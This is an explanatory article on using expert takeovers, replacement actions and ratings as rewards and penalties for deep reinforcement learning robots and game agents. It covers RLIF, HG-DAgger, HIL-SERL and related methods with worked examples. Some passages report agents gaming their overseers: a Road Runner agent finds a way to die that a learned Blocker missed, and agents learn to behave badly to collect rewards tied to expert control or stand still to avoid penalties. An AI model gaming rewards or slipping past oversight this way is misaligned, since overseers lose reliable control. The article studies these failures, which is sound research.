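# Turning Expert Corrections into Rewards and Penalties for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents

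## What a correction tells a learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error. It acts, receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks choose the actions and estimate how good they are. Normally an engineer writes the reward as a formula before training starts. For a robot unfolding cloth or a car in traffic, a good formula is very hard to write, and a simple one (1 for success, 0 otherwise) rewards the agent so rarely that it has little to learn from. A person watching can often see that something is going wrong.

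An expert can correct an agent by taking over the controls, demonstrating a better move, editing the result afterwards or giving it a mark. Each correction signals that the agent's behaviour should change. Most corrections are not numbers, but a learning algorithm needs numbers attached to particular moments. Engineers therefore have to decide what number to assign to each correction and which of the agent's actions it concerns.

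### Rewards, returns and critics

A state is the situation the agent faces at one moment, an action is what it does next, and the policy is the rule, here a neural network, that picks an action in each state. After every action the agent receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return from step t as the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones shrunk:

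Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the sum finite and favours quick success: at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if 17. It also sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks. For a robot that acts ten times a second, γ = 0.95 means looking about two seconds ahead. A penalty that arrives ten seconds after a mistake is then discounted to less than 1 percent of its size.

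Many methods also train a critic, or Q-function, a network that estimates the return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Its training target is

y = r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward just received, s′ the next state and a′ the action the policy would choose there. Training moves Q(s, a) towards y by reducing the squared difference between them. On the last step of an attempt, y is simply r. Because the target contains the critic's own estimate for the next state, the procedure has the name bootstrapping, and it carries value backwards through an attempt. Murphy works through a row of three cells with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for leaving the third cell at the right end, and all estimates starting at 0. After one successful attempt the right move in the third cell has the value 1. After the next, the right move in the second cell has 0.9, and one attempt later the first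 cell follows with 0.81. A penalty travels back along the same route.

The agent's past steps go into a replay buffer, which training samples repeatedly. Each entry holds a state, an action, a reward and the next state, which is all the target above needs. Since it does not matter who chose the action, the agent can learn from steps taken by an older version of its policy, from another controller's logs or from a human with a joystick. This is called off-policy learning, and it allows a system to train on an expert's actions and the agent's own together. However, combining off-policy data with neural networks and bootstrapping can make the critic's estimates diverge, even though each is harmless enough alone. Murphy reproduces a seven-state example in which every reward is zero and the learned parameters still grow without bound. One common remedy is to compute the targets with a frozen,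 slightly older copy of the critic.

### The forms of expert input

| Form | What the expert does | What the training system can store |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover (intervention) | Seizes control while the agent is acting | The moment of the takeover, the agent's steps before it, the expert's steps after it |
| Replacement action | Carries out or proposes a different action | The expert's choice for a given state, next to the agent's |
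| Correction after the attempt | Edits or redoes a finished attempt | Two complete versions |
| Rating | Gives praise, criticism or a score | One judgement on a step, a stretch or a whole attempt |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two attempts | One choice |

The forms of correction overlap, since an expert who takes over normally also supplies replacement actions. In an emergency stop, the expert halts the agent without proposing an alternative. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider such stops a supplement to other feedback because they are infrequent and contain too little information to define a reward on their own.

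Ratings and comparisons require the least effort from the expert, who only has to watch. However, Bıyık points out in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that each answer contains so little information that the robot may need many more rounds of interaction than it would with demonstrations. A choice between two attempts conveys at most one bit, however long the attempts were. It also matters how much behaviour the expert judges at once. Verdicts on single steps are easy to learn from but tedious to give. If the expert judges a whole attempt instead, they can see each step in context, but the agent can't tell which step earned the verdict.

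What a correction tells the agent also depends on when it is made. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish improvements made after the agent has finished from those made while it is still acting. When an editor rewrites a finished draft, both versions exist in full, so a training system can compare them. One proposal is to treat the pair as a preference for the edited version. A takeover cuts the agent's attempt short, so the system can only estimate whether the agent would have failed or recovered. People often step in before any error has occurred, because they expect one. A takeover is therefore evidence of the expert's forecast, and penalizing the agent for it assumes that the forecast was right.

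### Inside a single takeover

In an invented example, a robot has ten steps to insert a plug into a socket. It makes a mistake at step 4 and carries on. A watching expert takes over from step 7 and completes the insertion at step 10. This is close to real experiments. In *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), a robot arm used camera images to fit a peg into a matching hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, while a person supervised with a 3D mouse.

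This takeover contains three pieces of information: when it came (step 7), what the robot had been doing (its six steps, including the mistake) and what the expert did instead (the last four steps). *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) describes the human supervisor mathematically with two functions, which both take the recent history of states and actions as input. A gating function gives the probability that the person takes over now, and a human policy gives the actions that the person then chooses. Most methods use only part of the information in these three pieces.

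To find out what the timing depends on, Teegavarapu and colleagues asked eight people to supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, which gave 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. They also trained a separate, successful policy for each task and used its critic to judge the robot's behaviour. People tended to take over after the estimated value of the robot's situation had stopped rising or had begun to fall. Relative to the best available action, the robot's actions at takeover were nearly identical in value to its actions elsewhere, which suggests that people were not mainly reacting to bad actions as they happened. The sample was small and the critic's values were themselves learned estimates, but the finding fits the plug case well. The expert at step 7 is more likely responding to a lack of progress in the insertion than to the robot's action at step 6.

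Moments without a takeover contain information too. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) models the supervisor as someone who compares the action they would take with the one they expect from the robot, and who steps in when the expected gain exceeds the effort of doing so. Under this model, silence is mild approval, because it means the robot's behaviour was not bad enough to justify the effort of stepping in. Bıyık criticises systems that give every takeover the same penalty or treat it as just another demonstration, since both approaches lose much of what the person conveyed by stepping in at that point. But silence can also mislead. In the plug example, the expert was also silent at step 4, so a system that treats every silent step as approval would approve the mistake.

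The expert's own actions vary in quality. By the same measure, the eight participants' takeover actions were worse than both the trained policy's actions and human demonstrations. Some of the difference was in style. When a task allows a grasp from the left or the right, a supervisor who cannot see the robot's whole policy may steer it towards the side it was not going to use. Controlling a complicated body remotely adds further difficulties, and *ROVE* (2026), which deals with humanoid robots, treats takeover data as mixed in quality from the outset.

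### Copying the expert

The most direct way to use replacement actions is imitation learning, which trains the agent to predict what the expert would do and needs no reward. Its basic version, behavioural cloning, fits a policy to recordings of the expert at work. These recordings cover only the states that the expert reaches, so the agent's first error takes it somewhere the expert never went, where it is more likely to err again. In a task of T steps, a policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can incur an extra loss of up to T²ε (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*). With 100 steps and an error probability of one in a thousand, the extra loss can reach 10.

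Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It starts by training a policy on the expert's recordings. Then it lets that policy act, asks the expert for the right action in every state the policy visits, adds the answers to the data, retrains on everything collected so far, and repeats. In early rounds the expert's action may be the one carried out, with a probability β that shrinks over time. The data now include the states that the learner's own errors lead to, and after enough rounds the guarantee becomes

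J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

where J is the total cost of an attempt, ε now measures error on the states visited during training, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost if the expert handles everything after it. If the expert can recover from a slip within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². With u = 1, the term that was 10 in the example above falls to 0.1.

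DAgger is awkward for human experts because they have to give the right action while the agent is acting and their own inputs only sometimes take effect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that people perceive this as a lag in the controls and change their behaviour, which degrades the labels. In its human-gated version, the expert decides when to take over, keeps sole control, and hands back when the situation is safe. The system records the expert's actions only during these periods.

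Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behavioural cloning on a driving task, weaving between parked cars on a two-lane road. Every method began with a policy cloned from 10,000 expert labels and then went through five more rounds, most of which added 2,000 labels. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner had most of the control, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the perceived lag was the cause. HG-DAgger needs an expert who can recognise danger and react in time.

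In the plug example, HG-DAgger would keep steps 7 to 10 and discard steps 1 to 6. The robot would learn how this expert recovers from a bad insertion, but the new data would not identify step 4 as a mistake.

### Why the expert's skill sets a limit

The term J(expert) in the guarantee does not shrink with more data. Luo and colleagues derive a similar bound, in which the learner falls short of the best possible policy by at most the expert's own shortfall plus an error term. In their simulations, an imitating learner's score can closely match its expert's. On a two-legged walking task, the artificial experts scored about 110, 70 and 20, on a scale where 100 is the reference expert's score. When these experts took control at random on 85 percent of steps, HG-DAgger produced learners that scored 113, 70 and 20. The scores matched less closely on a task in which a robot hand rotates a pen. An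 expert that scored about 40 and stepped in only on large disagreements trained a learner that scored 60, but plain cloning had already reached 54.

Luo and colleagues argue that there is a way past the limit because, for many problems, it is easier to detect a mistake than to correct it optimally. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. The driver is right to intervene, but the car would do better to learn to avoid that situation than to copy the last-moment braking. They model the supervisor with one policy that judges how well the robot is doing and another, possibly much worse, that chooses the actions after a takeover. Someone who can't insert the peg by controlling the arm remotely may still be able to see that the arm is about to miss.

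The argument depends on experts taking over more often when the agent behaves badly, which Luo and colleagues explicitly assume. An expert can also detect a mistake without knowing where it occurred. The supervisors Teegavarapu and colleagues studied noticed stalled progress, and the plug expert at step 7 knows that the attempt is failing but may not know that step 4 is the reason.

Converting corrections into rewards is an attempt to use what experts are good at. RLIF, the method of Luo and colleagues, penalises the step just before an expert takes over, while other systems fit a reward model, a network that predicts the reward a person would give, to the corrected behaviour. The expert's actions can also be used for training. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes how the robot-learning system HIL-SERL stores them both with its demonstrations and in the replay buffer, where the critic can evaluate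 them like any other step. An agent that maximises a reward can prefer better actions than the expert's, and *OHP-RL* (2026) gives improvement beyond the intervention behaviour as a reason for bringing takeovers into reinforcement learning. But the agent has to find those better actions itself, which takes time and failed attempts on a physical robot, so copying a skilled expert may well be quicker.

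## Penalising the action that triggered a takeover

Luo and colleagues designed RLIF (Reinforcement Learning via Intervention Feedback) in 2023 for the same kind of supervision as HG-DAgger. Its rewards depend only on when the expert takes over, with no task reward. The agent receives −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, so it gets the highest possible return, 0, by never making the expert step in.

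Training runs in rounds:

1. The policy acts while the expert supervises. The expert can take over several times in one attempt.
2. For each takeover at step t, the system stores step t − 1 with a reward of −1. It stores all other steps, including the expert's own, with a reward of 0.
3. An off-policy algorithm trains the critic and the policy on everything collected so far, and the next round begins with the updated policy.

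The replay buffer can also start with a few recorded attempts, again with rewards of 0. Luo and colleagues trained the agent with RLPD, an existing algorithm for mixing recorded data with fresh experience, and changed only the rewards in its data.

### How the penalty reaches the mistake

In the plug example, the expert takes over from step 7, so the robot's action at step 6 receives −1 and the other nine steps receive 0. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that all the critic's estimates start at 0. Nothing after the takeover carries a penalty, so the value of the action at step 6 becomes −1. Bootstrapping then carries it backwards:

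step 5: 0 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9

step 4: 0 + 0.9 × (−0.9) = −0.81

The real mistake, at step 4, receives a less negative value than the action at step 6. The robot's first three actions were fine, but they also receive negative values of −0.59, −0.66 and −0.73.

Further attempts correct this. The policy chooses among the actions available in one state, so only the differences between their values matter. By step 6 the plug is already misaligned, and most other actions would have led to a takeover too, so they all look about equally bad. At step 4 the choice of action still matters. If the robot tries a different action in that state and finishes undisturbed, the critic learns a value near 0 for it, against −0.81 for the mistake. Once the policy chooses the better action, the target for step 3 uses that action's value, and the estimates for steps 1 to 3 climb back towards 0. This works only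 if the robot tries the better action at some point or finds it in the recorded attempts.

Luo and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.99 in their experiments. With this value, a penalty keeps 90 percent of its size ten steps earlier and 61 percent fifty steps earlier.

### The takeover rule and the guarantee

Most of their experiments replaced the person with a simulated expert, which judges the agent with a separate critic, Q_ref. In state s, the probability of a takeover is

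β, if Q_ref(s, expert's action) > Q_ref(s, agent's action) + δ

1 − β, otherwise

The margin δ sets how tolerant the expert is. With a small δ, even a slightly inferior action is likely to trigger a takeover. With β at about 0.95, the simulated expert overlooks one clear mistake in 20 and interrupts acceptable behaviour on one step in 20, so even a faultless agent would receive some penalties. Luo and colleagues found that a relative margin worked well in practice, with takeovers likely when the agent's action was worth less than about 97 percent of the expert's.

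Their main theorem limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

V* − V(learned) ≤ min(V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp) + δε/(1 − γ)

Each V is an expected return, measured by the true task reward, which the agent never sees. V* is the return of the best policy, V_exp is the return of the expert's own actions, and V_ref is the return of the reference policy, the standard by which the expert judges the agent. ε is the share of visited states in which the learned policy acts differently from the expert or from the reference policy, whichever is larger. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the small losses over the effective length of the task.

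The minimum sets RLIF apart from imitation. If the expert judges the agent purely by their own actions, V_ref equals V_exp, and Luo and colleagues treat this case as the bound for DAgger. In an invented example, γ is 0.99, the best return is 100, the reference policy's return is 95 and the return of the expert's own actions is 40. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, the last term is 10, so RLIF's shortfall is at most 15, while the bound for DAgger is 70. Luo and colleagues conclude that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger, but the theorem only compares worst cases, and a method can do much better than its worst case.

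The result depends on the assumption about timing. The proof requires β to exceed 0.5, so that takeovers are more likely after a bad action than after a good one. A policy that collects as few penalties as possible must then stay within δ of both the expert's and the reference policy's standard in every state, and adding up those gaps gives the last term of the bound. At β = 0.5, a takeover would be equally likely whatever the agent did, and the penalties would contain no information. The rule also assumes that the expert compares single actions at every moment. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that real supervisors respond to stalled progress instead, so the theorem assumes more precise judgement than most people have.

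Luo and colleagues tested the idea without neural networks on a six-by-six grid, where they computed the values exactly from the takeover penalties. The estimated values differed from the true ones, but the policy followed the correct route from start to goal.

### Results with simulated experts

The larger tests included the pen task (adroit-pen) and the walking task (walker2d). The pen score is the percentage of successes, and the walking score is scaled so that the reference expert scores 100. Every method started from the same small set of good recordings, 50 attempts for the pen and 10 for the walker. The interactive methods then went through 100 rounds of five attempts each.

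| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF, takeovers timed by value | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | Cloning the recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adroit-pen | about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 54 |
| adroit-pen | about 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 | 54 |
| adroit-pen | about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 54 |
| walker2d | about 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 44 |
| walker2d | about 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 | 44 |
| walker2d | about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 44 |

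RLIF did far better than HG-DAgger with weak experts, scoring 103 against 12 with the worst walking expert. With the worst expert on each of the two tasks, HG-DAgger also scored well below plain cloning, so copying bad corrections interfered with what the policy could learn from the good recordings. With the strongest walking expert, using rewards added little, and HG-DAgger with random takeovers scored 113, slightly more than RLIF.

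However, the expert in these tests was weak only in its actions. On walker2d, its judgement came from a critic trained on data from a policy that scored about 110. HG-DAgger had no access to this critic, because its simulated expert stepped in when its action differed from the agent's by more than a threshold. Luo and colleagues then weakened the expert's judgement as well. With the expert that scored about 20, RLIF's result dropped from 103 to 67 when the judgement was of medium quality and to 34 when it was poor, which is below plain cloning. An expert that acted well but judged poorly produced 79, with very large variation between runs, so good judgement helped RLIF more than good actions did on this task.

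The random-takeover column tests whether the timing of takeovers is informative. In those runs the expert stepped in regardless of what the agent was doing, so the −1 penalised arbitrary actions. Performance fell sharply on the pen task and under the weak walking expert, but random penalties still had some value. The walker scores were 107, 76 and 19, close to the experts' own 110, 70 and 20. Only the agent's actions are ever penalised, so even randomly timed penalties make the expert's actions look better, and RLIF probably became an indirect form of imitation. The middle score varied by about 50 points between runs, so the match may be partly luck.

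Some of the difference between the two columns could also come from the number of takeovers rather than their timing. Takeovers triggered by value became rarer as the agent improved, whereas random ones continued at the same rate. An improved agent under random supervision kept receiving penalties for good behaviour and had less time in control.

The choice of learning algorithm also mattered. On walker2d with takeovers timed by value, RLIF averaged 104, while a baseline built on IQL, another off-policy algorithm, averaged 38.

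### Peg and cloth on a real arm

Luo and colleagues then had a person supervise the real robot arm. The operator took control by touching the 3D mouse and gave it back by letting go of the mouse. The robot received ten commands a second, and each attempt was limited to five seconds, which was short enough for a penalty at the end to influence the first actions. The replay buffer started with five imperfect recordings.

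On the peg task, the robot succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets and computation. On the other task, hooking onto a piece of cloth and pulling it open, the robot succeeded in 95 percent of trials after seven rounds.

These results showed that a person's takeovers could train a real robot without any task reward. With only 20 trials per task, though, a robot that fails 10 percent of the time could still get a perfect score. Both tasks were also short, which keeps the penalty close to its cause. Later tests with real people were less favourable. In tests by Teegavarapu and colleagues, four participants supervised RLIF, and it failed to learn two simulated tasks within the allotted steps. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), it did poorly at inserting a USB plug with a real arm.

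### Blocking the action before it happens

Penalising whatever made a human step in is an older idea than RLIF. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to learn without causing a single catastrophe, meaning any action the overseer would not accept even at the start of training. In their scheme, the human sees each action before it takes effect. If the action is catastrophic, the human sends a safe one to the environment instead, and the agent receives a penalty for the action it proposed.

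A human cannot watch the millions of steps such agents need. Saunders and colleagues therefore had a human supervise for about four and a half hours, then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the human's decisions and supervise the remaining 12 to 24 hours. They tested the scheme on three Atari games, with catastrophes they chose themselves: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents trained under the scheme caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and in Road Runner the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

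For comparison, other agents received the penalty, but nothing blocked their actions after the human left. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in a game, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. These agents still caused catastrophes at a low rate. Saunders and colleagues traced the problem in Pong to forgetting. An agent that has learned to avoid a bad situation rarely meets it again, and continued training overwrites what the network learned about it. In an agent that had already mastered the game, the probability of a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and three in ten. When the experimenters turned off learning and had the agent always choose its most probable action, it no longer attempted catastrophic actions.

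The Space Invaders agent's catastrophe rate did not appear to approach zero either, even though its replay buffer had room for a million steps and should have helped against forgetting by preserving old penalties. Its algorithm also clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty could not outweigh the points the agent won by shooting.

Dying at the right moment in Road Runner lets the player repeat the first level, where points are easier to collect. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent discovered that it could wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, which the Blocker did not recognise as dangerous. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human's 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

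They also restricted the experiments to catastrophes that a player can avoid by changing course at the last moment. This excludes losing a point in Pong, where the decisive error may have happened hundreds of frames earlier. The failed plug insertion also resulted from an earlier error, at step 4, which the expert could have blocked only by recognising the mistake before the robot made it.

Human time limits the scheme further. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

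time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

Collecting 120 examples of attempted catastrophes in Pong took a little over four hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes). It was this quick only because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes so often. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it attempted about one catastrophe per 100,000 observations, and collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days. Any method that learns from takeovers faces the same difficulty, because the supervisor steps in less often as the agent improves.

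### Predicting when a human will step in

Companies that test self-driving cars and delivery robots already record every disengagement, the moment when the safety monitor switches off the automatic control. Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) used such records in *LaND* to train a small wheeled robot to drive along pavements. A person followed the robot with a remote control and disengaged it when it hit an obstacle or drove into the street or a driveway, or was about to. They then steered it back onto the pavement and switched the automatic control on again.

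Their system has no reward or critic. A neural network takes the current camera image and a sequence of planned steering commands, and predicts the probability of a disengagement at each future step. The robot compares many possible sequences, picks the one with the lowest total probability, carries out its first command and plans again. Disengagements are rare in the data, so Kahn and colleagues made sure half of the sequences in each training batch ended in one. The robot controlled only its change of heading, so it could not avoid disengagements by standing still, as many agents with a takeover penalty can.

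The training data covered 17.4 kilometres and contained 1,926 disengagements, about one every nine metres. On 2.3 kilometres of new pavement, the robot travelled 87.5 metres on average before a disengagement. A policy cloned from the same data averaged 13.4 metres, and a conventional reinforcement learning method, which received −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise, averaged 2.0 metres.

That reward is almost the same as RLIF's, and it produced the worst result of the three. Kahn and colleagues had to rebuild this baseline from existing components because its inventors had not published their code, and the reproduction was imperfect. The gap may be due more to the older algorithm and the fixed dataset than to the reward. But the prediction task also has a built-in advantage, because the network learns directly from recorded outcomes over the next several steps instead of relying on its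 own estimates, as a bootstrapping critic does.

Additional training on data from a 1.3-kilometre stretch of pavement improved the robot further, raising its average distance between disengagements on that stretch from 101.2 to 218.3 metres. The improvement may partly reflect familiarity with the place, since both measurements were taken there.

### Adding the penalty to a task reward

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, combined a takeover penalty with an ordinary reward for driving. Their simulated car had to turn left across traffic that would not yield, or keep its place in a dense motorway jam. It received +10 for completing the manoeuvre, −10 for a crash and small adjustments for speed or steering. A takeover subtracted 10 points, the same as a crash.

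The penalty applies only to the first moment of human control, because the agent isn't to blame for situations that result from the human's driving. In the plug example, RLIF penalises step 6, the robot's last action before the takeover, whereas Wu and colleagues penalise step 7, the expert's first action. Their replay buffer therefore pairs the penalty with the human's rescue action, and the critic learns a low value for the action that prevented the crash. A separate part of their training counteracts this by making the policy copy human actions.

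The timing of the penalty can affect the outcome. In *ROVE*, a humanoid robot that learned to erase a whiteboard succeeded in 65 percent of trials when the penalty came after the operator had adapted to the robot's posture, and in 50 percent when it came at the start of the takeover.

An extra penalty might also change which policy is best at the original task. Wu and colleagues argue that theirs does not, and they rely on a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. It concerns extra rewards of the form

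F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Over an attempt these rewards cancel from one step to the next, so they cannot make one policy better than another. Wu and colleagues set Φ to the penalty divided by γ for unacceptable states and to 0 for all others. A step into an unacceptable state then costs exactly the penalty, and a step between acceptable states costs nothing. If humans always step in just before an unacceptable state, they conclude, the takeover penalty has the required form.

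The proof has a gap. The rewards cancel only if a step from an unacceptable state back to an acceptable one earns a bonus, about 10.5 points at Wu and colleagues' discount factor of 0.95, and the training reward contains no such bonus. A simpler argument supports the conclusion when the best policy never triggers a takeover. The penalty then lowers only the returns of other policies, so the best one stays the best. An overcautious supervisor who interrupts good driving breaks this condition. Wu and colleagues doubt that people can judge consistently enough for their theorem, because attention varies, supervisors disagree, and nobody can identify every state precisely from images.

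To keep the comparisons repeatable, Wu and colleagues trained the cars with a model of a human driver that took over under fixed conditions. In one test, they replaced a third of this model's actions with random ones but left the timing of the takeovers unchanged. A method that used the takeovers and the penalty but did not copy the human's actions drove about 4 percent further than before, while one that also copied them drove about 2 percent less far. The differences are small, but they agree with the argument of Luo and colleagues that a penalty can work despite poor corrections if they come at the right time. Wu and colleagues' full system learned faster than either method. They credit much of its final performance to how it selected human actions from the replay buffer, and count the penalty as one of several useful parts.

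Current systems also tend to combine the penalty with a task reward. Zhang and colleagues give −1 for the step before a takeover and +10 for success. *Res-HIL* (2026) adds a penalty to its success reward for several steps before the takeover, with smaller penalties for earlier steps.

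## Scoring the expert's replacement action

A takeover penalty lowers the value of the agent's action, while the expert's replacement action identifies a better one. Most systems that learn from takeovers store the replacement, but they differ in whether it counts for more than the agent's own actions and in how they quantify the difference.

HIL-SERL gives the expert's replacement action no special score. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, in which one or two robot arms learn from camera images while an operator with a 3D mouse takes over when necessary. The main reward is for finishing the task. For each task, the team trained a classifier on about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, and the robot receives a positive reward only when this classifier detects success.

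The expert's steps go into both the demonstration buffer, which starts with 20 to 30 recordings, and the ordinary replay buffer, while the robot's steps go only into the replay buffer. Each training batch takes half its steps from each buffer, so the critic trains on the expert's steps more often than their number would suggest.

Suppose that success in the plug example earns 1 at step 10 and that γ = 0.9. The expert's actions at steps 7 to 10 then get values of 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1, purely because the insertion succeeded. Once the policy has learned to recover as the expert did, bootstrapping carries the value further back, to 0.66 at step 6 and 0.53 at step 4, so the mistake gets credit for the recovery. Luo, Xu and colleagues warn operators against repeatedly making long interventions that end in success, because these inflate the critic's estimates early in training and can make learning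 unstable. In their experience, the robot improved faster when operators made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

With this scheme, the robots succeeded 100 percent of the time on every task, including inserting a memory card and assembling a shelf. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a timing belt took 6. The robots did more than copy their operators, since policies cloned from a similar amount of human data succeeded in 50 percent of trials on average and needed 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds under this scheme.

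Other groups have since used HIL-SERL as a baseline and got much worse results on some tasks. One weakness is that the critic cannot learn that the expert's action at step 7 is better than the robot's until the reward for success has propagated back to that step. The expert expressed that judgement by taking over, but HIL-SERL does not use it.

### Why a reward for the expert's steps backfires

Neither part of the obvious scheme, a reward of +1 for the expert's action and −1 for the action it replaced, works well. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The −1 fails because the critic's training target includes the value of the next state, and the replaced action was never executed, so its next state is unknown. The next state is known for the expert's action, but the agent receives the +1 whenever the expert is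 in control, so its best way to collect reward is to behave so badly that the expert always takes over. In a preliminary experiment, the agent learned nothing useful however much help it got.

Their alternative, first presented in 2023, sets the values directly instead of the rewards. At every expert-controlled step the system stores both actions, and training adds this term to the critic's error:

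(Q(s, expert's action) − 1)² + (Q(s, agent's action) + 1)²

The term pulls the two values towards +1 and −1 and needs no next state. The critic also bootstraps on all recorded steps with a reward of zero, which spreads these values to situations where nobody intervened. The method doesn't use a task reward.

Peng and colleagues tested it with real people supervising simulated cars. In heavy traffic, after 40,000 steps with the human in control for 37 percent of them, the car reached its destination in 86 percent of test drives. The success rate was 5 percent for HG-DAgger and 70 percent for a conventional algorithm trained on a hand-written reward for a million steps. Without bootstrapping, the method's success rate fell to 22 percent. Peng and colleagues ran the rival human-supervised methods fewer times and reported the best checkpoint of each run, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

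A value of +1 here marks the action the expert took, whether or not it was the best one. Peng and colleagues assume that the human always demonstrates the desired behaviour, and they found that poor demonstrations damage learning. Without a task reward, the agent has no other standard it could use to improve on the expert.

### Ranking one action above the other

Fixed values are hard to combine with a task reward. If success earns 1 and γ = 0.99, a perfect action 50 steps before the end is worth about 0.6, so forcing its value to +1 contradicts the reward. *OHP-RL* reports this problem with Peng and colleagues' method, which it used as a baseline. To limit the distortion, it lowered the expert's target to 0.1 and applied it only to the first step of each takeover.

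A ranking avoids the conflict because it constrains only the difference between the two values. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, use one in their method ICoPro. The expert doesn't take over. Instead, they review short stretches of finished play and may propose a better action for a moment of their choice. Training then reduces

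max over all actions a of [Q(s, a) + ℓ(a)] − Q(s, expert's action)

where ℓ(a) is 0 for the expert's action and a fixed margin C for every other. Suppose that C is 0.1 and that the critic values the agent's action at 0.6 and the expert's at 0.5. The loss is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, and it reaches 0 once the expert's action leads every alternative by 0.1. The task reward still determines whether the two values end up near 0.5 or near 50. Because the formula searches for the strongest rival, ICoPro works only with a finite list of actions, such as the buttons of a game controller.

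ICoPro first trains the critic on the expert's proposals alone until it reproduces most of them. It then trains the critic on the task reward and the ranking together, so that bootstrapping spreads the effect of each proposal to other states. The expert labels at most 1 percent of the agent's steps. On the other steps, ICoPro treats the action rated highest by an older copy of the critic as the expert's proposal, which keeps the policy from drifting.

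Jiang and colleagues tested ICoPro mainly with trained agents as simulated experts. In the Atari game Boxing, where the expert scored 66, ICoPro reached 62 with the larger of two label budgets. The same learning algorithm without corrections scored 2, and an adapted version of Peng and colleagues' method scored 8, or 13 with the task reward added. In Seaquest, ICoPro scored 1,275, above its expert's 1,072. Jiang and colleagues attribute the poor results of Peng and colleagues' method to its fixed values. But Peng and colleagues designed it for live takeovers, with a human in control for about a third of the time, so labelling only 1 percent of steps is a harsh test. The simulated experts also corrected the moments at which their own critic estimated the largest loss of value, which a person would find less reliably. In a small test with human labels, ICoPro scored 7.8 in Pong with 500 proposals,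 while a policy cloned from the same labels scored −11.3.

OHP-RL applies the comparison to the policy instead of the critic. For each takeover, training reduces

β(s) × (distance from the expert's action − distance from the replaced action)

so the policy's action moves towards the first and away from the second. The weight β(s) comes from a separate network. In states where the expert took over, its training target is σ(Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, current policy's action)), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the critic rates the two actions equally, the target is 0.5, and it falls as the policy's action improves. With a success reward of 1, the values differ by roughly 1 at most, which keeps the target between about 0.27 and 0.73. The pull towards the expert therefore weakens but never vanishes. In states the robot handles alone, a second term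 pushes β towards 0.

On a real robot arm, OHP-RL pushed a ball to its goal in 70 percent of trials and moved a sandbag in 68 percent. HIL-SERL succeeded in 36 percent of trials with the ball and 16 percent with the sandbag, and the modified version of Peng and colleagues' method in 32 and 34 percent. But SiLRI, which imitates takeovers to varying degrees, nearly matched OHP-RL on the sandbag, with 66 percent.

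In an ablation on an easier task, pressing a bell, fixing β at 0.5 lowered success from 100 to 76 percent. When the network had a constant target of 0.5 at takeovers but could learn low weights elsewhere, success stayed at 100 percent, though the robot took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. Most of the gain in reliability thus seems to come from reducing the expert's influence where the robot copes alone, and less from the critic's comparison of the two actions.

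### Adding a value floor

Ranking the expert's action above the robot's sets the order of their values but not how high they are. If the expert's action has a true value of 0.7, a critic can still rank the two correctly by giving it 0.1 and the robot's action 0, but bootstrapping will pass the low estimate on to all earlier steps. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines the ranking with a lower limit on value learned from human successes.

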